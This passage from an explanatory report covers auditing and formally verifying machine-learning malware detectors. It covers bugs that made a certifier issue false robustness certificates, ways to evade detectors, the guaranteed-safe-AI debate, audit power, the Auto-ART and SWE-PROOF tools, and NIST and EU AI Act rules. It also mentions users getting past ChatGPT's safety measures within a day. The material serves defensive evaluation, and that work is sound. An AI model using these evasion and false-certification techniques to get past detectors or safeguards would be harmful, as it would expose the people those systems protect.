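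A certificate also depends on the code that calculates it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier that Leino and colleagues had published in 2021. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. For a detector with two outputs, let $m(x)$ be the "malicious" output minus the "harmless" one. If

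$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for all inputs, then an input with $m(x) > 0$ keeps its verdict for every change shorter than $m(x)/L$. With $m(x) = 0.5$ and $L = 2$, the certified distance is 0.25. If a bug makes the program calculate 0.02 for $L$, it certifies a distance of 25.

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the certifier issue false certificates. The first exploited a tiny number that the program added to avoid dividing by zero, which made $L$ come out too small for layers with small weights. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. These changes cancel out, so the classifier was no more robust than before. The certifier nevertheless reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust. The researchers found adversarial examples within the certified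 distance for 8,682 of the images it had declared robust.

The second flaw was in the code that compares outputs. When all the outputs were equal, the program certified the input for changes of any size, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. An attacker who knew the weights could search for such inputs. The third flaw was a rounding error that made $L$ zero for a network with extremely small weights, so every certified distance became infinite.

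Fixing these bugs would not have been enough, because the certifier estimated how much each layer can stretch its input with a method that approaches the answer from below. Stopping early can therefore give a value of $L$ that is too small. Tobler and colleagues replaced that method with one that approaches from above. They wrote the new certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The specification requires that whenever the certifier accepts an output, no input within the stated distance changes the verdict. The certifier calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

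This reduced usefulness only slightly on an easy task. On a digit classifier trained to be robust, the new program certified 95.74% of test images, and the old one certified 95.76%. Attacks left the answer unchanged on about 97.5%, so the true share of robust images is between 95.74% and about 97.5%. Calculating the bounds took 17 minutes, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The results were much weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The classifier was only 57.7% accurate, calculating the bounds took 19 hours, and 35.95% of images were both correctly classified and certified.

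The proof of the verified certifier assumes several standard mathematical facts, and the certifier handles only fully connected networks without bias terms. More importantly, Tobler and colleagues note that their specification treats the network as if it used real numbers, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic. The proof therefore covers rounding in the certifier but not in the detector, so it does not rule out the kind of backdoor that Szász and colleagues built.

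### The software around the model

A feature-space proof covers only what happens after other software has turned a file into numbers. Errors in that software can make two different files look the same to the model, or prevent the model from receiving any input. If a malicious file crashes the feature extractor and the product lets unread files through, the file evades detection without being scored. Even a model that reads raw bytes, such as MalConv, accepts only a limited number of them, so a proof about its input does not cover bytes past that limit.

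Gimenez and colleagues' guarantee for their monotone detectors is about programs rather than feature values, so it also depends on how features are extracted. It relies on the claim that the permitted transformations can never lower any of the 40 features. Gimenez and colleagues support this claim by reasoning about each feature, but their two-line proof assumes it. A bug in the code that counts a program's imports could therefore make the claim false without changing the proof.

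A proof also applies to one version of a model. McFadden and colleagues retrained their Android detectors every month. At the 40 seconds per sample quoted earlier, one computer would need about 46 days to re-prove robustness for 100,000 samples, so the next version would arrive before it finished. A detector with a monotone architecture keeps its guarantee through retraining because the guarantee does not depend on its weights. Chen and colleagues' rule-based detectors must be checked again after each retraining.

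A much smaller change can also invalidate a proof. If an operator of the two-feature detector raises the threshold from 0.8 to 1.05 to reduce false alarms, some inputs can evade it again, even though its weights stay the same.

The product might not use the model's verdict. Many security products skip files from trusted publishers, reuse old verdicts to save time, or let a file run if the scan takes too long. Each of these rules can let malware through even though the theorem about the model remains true. Covering them would require specifying the whole product and proving a property such as "no file runs unless the current model has scored it below the threshold". That is ordinary software verification, which is often practical for small, stable components, but it is separate from proving that the model is robust.

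### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers have also had a version of this argument about AI as a whole. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of high-stakes systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. They propose three components: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation.

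One argument against relying on tests is historical. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Another argument is that an adversary may always be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

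The defences that failed a second test show that the last point applies directly to detectors. The comparison with bridges is weaker. Engineers can learn a bridge's loads from experience because rivers and traffic do not search for the design's weakest point. A detector's "load" is whatever attackers choose to send, which a theory of the detector does not predict.

Critics reply that the proposal shifts the difficulty to modeling the physical world. A proof applies to symbols, so a guarantee about the world can be no better than the model of it. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, might require modeling human bodies in far more detail than is scientifically possible. The critics point out that engineers used formal methods to check the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software for internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely.

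Much of this objection does not apply to a detector. Files and network packets are already symbols, and the detector is a program with known weights. The property "the detector flags every version of this file that these edits can produce" does not require a model of anyone's body or of society. One supporter made a similar point, replying that the critics had attacked a much broader claim than the proposals make. Proving that a machine will not make certain known pathogens is a more modest goal than proving in general that a sequence is harmless.

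The rest of the objection is still serious. A detector's world model has to describe what attackers can do, and Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires it to include all the relevant effects, with a margin of caution where feasible. For evasion, this means $S \subseteq B$. Malware authors invent new techniques, so nobody can show that a list of edits is complete. The critics are right that the hardest part of the problem is now getting the model right. The LokiBot example suggests that a model can leave something out even when specialists write it for a known attack.

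Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two components each fail at a rate of at most $1/n$, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most $1/n^2$. One of their examples is combining several models to detect malicious inputs. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks would then jointly miss one in 10,000. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for accidents, but an attacker can look for inputs that pass both detectors. McFadden and colleagues' learned policy still succeeded on most samples against detectors quite unlike the one it was trained against, which suggests that different detectors share many weaknesses.

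Defenders of the approach answer that every method depends on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes them explicit so others can inspect them. The CADP study supports this, because the LokiBot models are written out and a reader can notice the missing flag, whereas a tester may never write down the assumptions behind a sandbox test. But an explicit assumption can still be hard to interpret. A limit of 0.1% on each of 2,381 features is precise, yet hardly anyone could work out which edits to a real program it permits.

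Someone also has to do the inspecting. The certifier that Tobler and colleagues broke had public code, but its flaws remained until they looked for them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to produce a certificate that others can audit, but the organizers of the 2026 verification competition still described checkable certificates for positive results as a longer-term goal. An auditor who searches for evasions can state the permitted edits, the budget and the test for continued harm just as explicitly, so this defence supports documenting assumptions as much as it supports proving theorems.

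## Designing an audit that limits false assurance

An organisation can judge whether a clean audit reflects a sound detector or a weak search by running the same search on detectors it knows to be weak. This check is useful only if the audit report describes the search in full and the developer has not tuned the detector to pass that search.

### Measuring an audit's power

Someone outside the audit team makes 20 copies of the detector and plants one weakness in each, for example by retraining the copy to clear any file with an unusual combination of features. The auditors search every copy without knowing what to look for. The share of planted weaknesses they find estimates the audit's *power*, the chance that it finds a weakness when there is one. If they find 17 of the 20, the estimate is 85%. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to 97%. Finding 85 of 100 would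 narrow it to between 76% and 91%.

The power determines how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. Suppose that a detector has a 50% chance of containing an exploitable weakness before the audit, and that the audit raises no false alarms because the auditors confirm every evasion. Of 200 such detectors, 100 are weak and 100 are sound. An audit with 85% power exposes 85 of the weak ones and passes the other 15, along with all 100 sound ones. The chance that a detector with a clean result is weak is therefore 15/115, or 13%. In general, with a prior chance $\pi$ and power $w$,

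$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{\pi(1-w)}{\pi(1-w) + (1-\pi)}.$$

At 40% power, 60 of 100 weak detectors pass, and a clean result lowers the chance that a detector is weak only from 50% to 60/160, or 37.5%. This chance is also uncertain because the power is uncertain. After a clean result, it is 28% if the true power is 62%, the lower end of the interval, and 3% if the true power is 97%. The prior chance matters just as much. Many published defences have failed a second test, so someone might reasonably put the prior chance that a new design is weak at 90%. A clean result at 85% power would then lower it only to 57%.

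An average can also hide a kind of weakness that the audit usually misses. If the three missed weaknesses were the only three that needed two changes at once, the audit may be almost unable to detect that kind. The auditor should plant several weaknesses of each kind and report the results for each kind separately.

Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimated power too high. Someone has to think of a weakness before planting it, so it probably resembles attacks the auditors know about. It also tends to come from one deliberate change, whereas a natural weakness may come from thousands of weights interacting badly. The AutoAdvExBench results suggest how large the difference can be. The best ensemble scored 87% on the teaching versions and 37% on the real implementations, though the 37% may understate its power. Using 87% as the power would put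 the chance of a remaining weakness after a clean result at 12%, while using 37% would put it at 39%.

One remedy is to hide the planted weaknesses better, as SoundnessBench did with counterexamples. Another is to use known natural weaknesses. An organisation can give the auditors an old version of its detector that attackers are known to have evaded, leave that attack out of the catalogue, and see whether the audit finds the weakness independently. Neither remedy helps against the planted failures that Goldwasser and colleagues proved no practical audit can detect.

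### What a clean report has to state

Even a powerful audit is hard to interpret without a description of what the auditors did. A report needs at least the following.

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Shows which changes the search permitted and how the auditors checked that altered samples still did harm |
| Access | A search that saw only verdicts is weak evidence about an attacker with a leaked copy of the model |
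| Budget | "None found" after 20 queries per sample means less than after 20,000 |
| Attacks tried | Shows what the search left out, which attacks failed to run and which ones the developer trained on |
| Success against budget | Shows whether the number of evasions was still rising when the search stopped |
| False-positive rate | A detector that flags everything passes any evasion test |
| Planted weaknesses | Gives the audit's power, by kind of weakness |
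| Model version | Ties the result to particular weights, a threshold and feature-extraction software |
| Voiding events | Tells the operator when the result no longer applies |

The earlier worked example shows why it matters how evasions grow with the query budget. That search evaded the detector on 120 of 950 samples after 500 queries per sample. Suppose the count was 60 after 125 queries and 90 after 250. Each doubling of the budget then added 30 evasions, with no sign that the next would add fewer. If the count was instead 110 after 125 queries and 118 after 250, the search had found nearly all the evasions it could. The evasion rate after 500 queries would be 12.6% in both cases.

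The events that void an audit should include any retraining, change of threshold or update to the feature-extraction software, a leak of the model's weights, and the publication of an attack outside the audit's catalogue. Good records make an audit easier to repeat. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of formally verified software fixes and stores the attacks that failed against each one, so that a later auditor can replay them. It also records the version of the checking code behind most of its 48,227 results, as that code went through 625 versions in about five weeks. When a check became stricter, the team could identify the results it affected and redo 102 of them. The records also distinguish a check that passed from one that did not apply. Detector audits need the same distinction, because a gradient-based attack that cannot run on a decision tree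 should not be recorded as having failed against it.

### When the developer chooses the attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. It adds that the difficulty and time involved make evaluations of new defences less rigorous.

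Developers also have little reason to search hard for weaknesses, because finding them delays the product or makes its figures worse. They can get a clean report by using weak attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, suggests that robustness figures are systematically inflated because the people who propose a defence choose the attacks used to test it and report average results.

A developer can also make a well-known set of attacks useless as a test by training on it. For example, an audit of McFadden and colleagues' hardened random forest that used only the attack the model was trained on would have accurately reported a large improvement against that attack.

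Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose a developer with a weak detector commissions five audits, each with 85% power, and publishes only a clean one. If the audits miss weaknesses independently, the chance that at least one comes back clean is

$$1 - 0.85^5 \approx 56\%,$$

instead of 15% for a single audit. With a prior chance of 50%, the published result lowers the chance of a weakness only to 36%, about as much as a single audit with 40% power would.

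The developer and auditor can limit false assurance by agreeing on the attacks, budget and pass mark in advance, and by publishing every audit they start. But the auditor should choose some attacks without telling the developer, and will need new ones for the next test once the developer has repaired the detector against those. Paying auditors for confirmed evasions instead of a favourable report would also help, although it may encourage them to report trivial ones.

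### What Auto-ART checks

A standard program can take some of these choices away from the developer. Auto-ART, an open-source framework that Talluri released in April 2026, contains more than 50 attacks. It screens a model for signs of misleading gradients, attacks it under several kinds of limit, and compares the results with pass marks the user sets.

The screening looks for three signs. The first is an average gradient size above 0.1. The second is a difference of more than 0.15 between the results of attacks that use the model's internals and attacks that do not. If an attack without that information does much better, misleading gradients probably weakened the attack that had it. The third is a gradient that is highly sensitive to random noise in the input. Auto-ART's combined test warns the user when at least two of the three appear.

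As Talluri defines it, this test could miss the simplest kind of gradient masking. A detector that rounds its features has an average gradient size well below 0.1, and a little noise would probably leave its gradient at zero. The difference between attacks would then be the only sign of masking, and the test requires more than one sign for a warning.

Talluri reports that the screening detected 11 of 12 set-ups (92%) known to have misleading gradients. However, he chose the 0.1 threshold to reach that rate on the same 12, so the result is weak evidence of how the screening would perform on a new model. The test also could not measure false warnings, because all 12 set-ups had the problem. In a separate test on ten image classifiers from a public leaderboard, the gradient-size check flagged two, with values of 0.11 and 0.14. These were the least robust of the ten, but the test does not establish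 that their gradients were misleading.

Talluri tested ten classifiers from a leaderboard for resistance to attacks that cap the change to each pixel. When Talluri also allowed attacks with other limits, such as a cap on the total change summed over all pixels, average robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower than under the original cap, and 23.5 points lower under the most damaging kind of limit. A developer who tested only the original kind of attack would have greatly overestimated the models' resistance.

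Auto-ART reports the worst result, but its overall security score still uses an average:

$$0.4 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times (1 - \text{mean attack success}) + 0.2 \times \text{certified share}.$$

Suppose a model with 99% accuracy and no certificates resists nine attacks completely, but a tenth always succeeds. Its mean attack success is 10% and its score is 0.76. An attacker would use the tenth attack every time. Replacing the mean with the worst case would lower the score to 0.40.

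All ten classifiers sort small colour photographs, and Talluri cautions that the thresholds may need adjusting for other data and models. He also notes that the gradient check is less informative for components without a usable gradient, which include the decision trees in many malware detectors. Auto-ART is therefore a convenient way to run a broad set of attacks, but an auditor of a malware detector would need to plant weaknesses relevant to that detector and measure again how often Auto-ART detects them.

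### Which method for which task

An organisation that relies on a detector, such as a company that scans email attachments, usually needs several kinds of evidence because no single method covers the whole product.

The company can use proof for narrow properties of small or specially designed components. For instance, it could prove that the code that counts a file's imports never returns a lower number after someone adds one, and use a monotone classifier so that the score never falls when the count rises. It would probably not try to prove much more, for reasons Vassilev and colleagues give. In fields such as avionics and cryptography, the cost of formal methods has largely confined them to uses where regulations require them. Verifiers for neural networks also have to handle larger models and more types of calculation, and keep up with rapid changes in the code.

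Adversarial testing suits the whole product, including the parts that have no written specification. An auditor can send altered attachments through the real mail system and discover that it skips files from trusted senders or lets attachments through when the scanner times out. Vassilev and colleagues point out that such testing is worthwhile even though it cannot find everything, because closing off many routes may make an attack require more resources than some attackers have. They also warn that organisations facing high stakes may need measures beyond it.

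Statistical methods can estimate error rates for a stated source of inputs. If the company draws attachments at random from last month's mail, it can estimate the false-positive rate and the miss rate on ordinary malware, and use the zero-failure bound to limit the rate of any kind of error that does not appear in the sample. These estimates apply only to mail like last month's, so they do not cover an attacker who changes tactics.

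Monitoring after release shows what attackers do in practice. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which passed pages to human analysts when it was uncertain. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, rather than optimisation, the basis of most published attacks. An audit that tried only gradient-based attacks could have missed them. Because the analysts received only pages about which the detector was uncertain, an operator also has to examine a random sample of the items the detector clears, and follow up reports from users, to find confident mistakes. Any new technique that monitoring reveals belongs in the threat model for the next audit.

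### Using search to check a specification

Search can also test the parts of a proof that a verifier does not check. *SWE-PROOF*, published in September 2026, does this for ordinary software. Ma and colleagues started with 500 real problem reports from a standard programming benchmark, each with a known fix. For each report, an AI agent wrote a formal specification of the correct behaviour and a model of the fix in a language that a verifier can process. A verifier then proved that the model met the specification. They repeated this in three verification languages and built a further set from 266 larger tasks.

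Such a proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore had AI auditors attack each specification without seeing the known fix. One auditor tried to write a faulty program that still satisfied the specification. Another looked for cases where the specification and the problem report disagreed. A third looked for differences between the verified model and the code it represented, and a fourth checked whether the specification gave away the answer. An auditor's opinion was not enough to reject a specification. A faulty program, for example, counted as a successful attack only if the verifier accepted it. Each successful attack sent the work back for revision and became a permanent test case.

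They also required every specification to reject the original faulty code, and all 1,709 faulty versions failed verification. These are natural defects, the kind recommended earlier for measuring an audit's power. The verifier also rejected 99.2% of 25,457 versions with one small artificial change. These tests measure the strength of the specifications, not the auditors' ability to find flaws. The verifier needed about 87 hours for the test cases that tried to break the specifications, compared with about 8 hours for the released proofs that the fixes were correct.

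Ma and colleagues then used the collection to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic. Working without a specification, it wrote fixes that passed the benchmark's hidden tests on 85.0% of the 500 problems. An adversarial auditor then searched for inputs on which those fixes behaved differently from the known ones. It found such inputs for 26.8% of the 500 problems, or about 32% of the fixes that had passed, leaving 58.2% of the problems with a passing fix and no difference found. Some of the fixes that differed may still be acceptable, since a problem report does not always determine what should happen on every input.

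Giving the model a correct specification raised its success on the hidden tests to 95.1% on average. Asking it to write its own did not help, and its success rate was between 83.8% and 85.6%, depending on the language. The model could nearly always prove its successful fixes against the specifications it had written, but the auditors rejected about half of those specifications. In a separate test of writing specifications alone, 56% passed. The most common fault was that the specification covered only part of the required behaviour. Prelipcean and Dima's attack trees risk the same kind of omission.

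The auditors rejected almost none of the finished specifications in the collection, but Ma and colleagues had revised each one until the attacks failed, so the low rejection rate is not independent evidence of quality. They therefore calibrated the audit on specifications that models had written during the evaluation, where faults were common. A stronger model audited these again without seeing the original verdicts, voting three times on each. The votes agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The auditors had not seen whether the models solved the problems, yet the odds that a model had solved the problem were 13.5 times as high when its specification passed (95% interval about 8 to 23).

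Neither figure measures the audit's power to detect omissions in a specification. Three votes from one model may agree because they share a blind spot, and a specification can be incomplete even when the fix is correct. Measuring that power would require testing the audit on specifications with known omissions. Ma and colleagues describe the auditors' verdicts as "evidence rather than proof".

A detector's developer could test a permitted set $B$ in the same way. A separate team would receive a description of the attack but not of $B$, and try to produce a harmful version that lies outside $B$. A sandbox would check that each version still did harm, and the developer would revise $B$ after every success. Someone working this way from a description of LokiBot might have noticed that the models CADP checked lacked the control-server condition.

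### What NIST and the EU ask for

The NIST guide does not require proof or any other method. Vassilev and colleagues state that it is voluntary and has no legal force. They name three defences against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three reduce accuracy and add computing time. Vassilev and colleagues say that designing models that resist evasion and stay accurate is an open problem.

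Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems. According to Talluri, the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples but does not specify how to evaluate resistance to them. On that reading, the Act does not require a mathematical proof, and a developer could rely on an audit, a proof or both. Recital 77, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers systems that also fall under the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products. Developers of these systems can demonstrate compliance with the Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the essential requirements of those rules, but the Act's robustness and accuracy requirements still apply.

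Many security detectors may not be high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a power network. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that only flags malware in a power company's network would fit that exclusion, while a system that also shuts down equipment to protect people might not.

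Products such as medical devices follow a different rule. According to the European Commission, an AI system used as a safety component of a regulated product is high-risk if the product must also undergo third-party assessment. The 2026 amendment to the Act changed the definition of a safety component. According to EUR-Lex, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The amended definition, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also includes components whose failure endangers health and safety. A detector that protects an insulin pump from tampering could therefore count, even though its purpose is cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that the Commission, in a separate document, expected AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected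 devices to be high-risk. That document predates the amendment, so it does not settle how regulators will apply the new definition.

The amendment also postponed the requirements. Cooley, a law firm, dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Auto-ART's documentation of its compliance checks still lists August 2026 as the application date.
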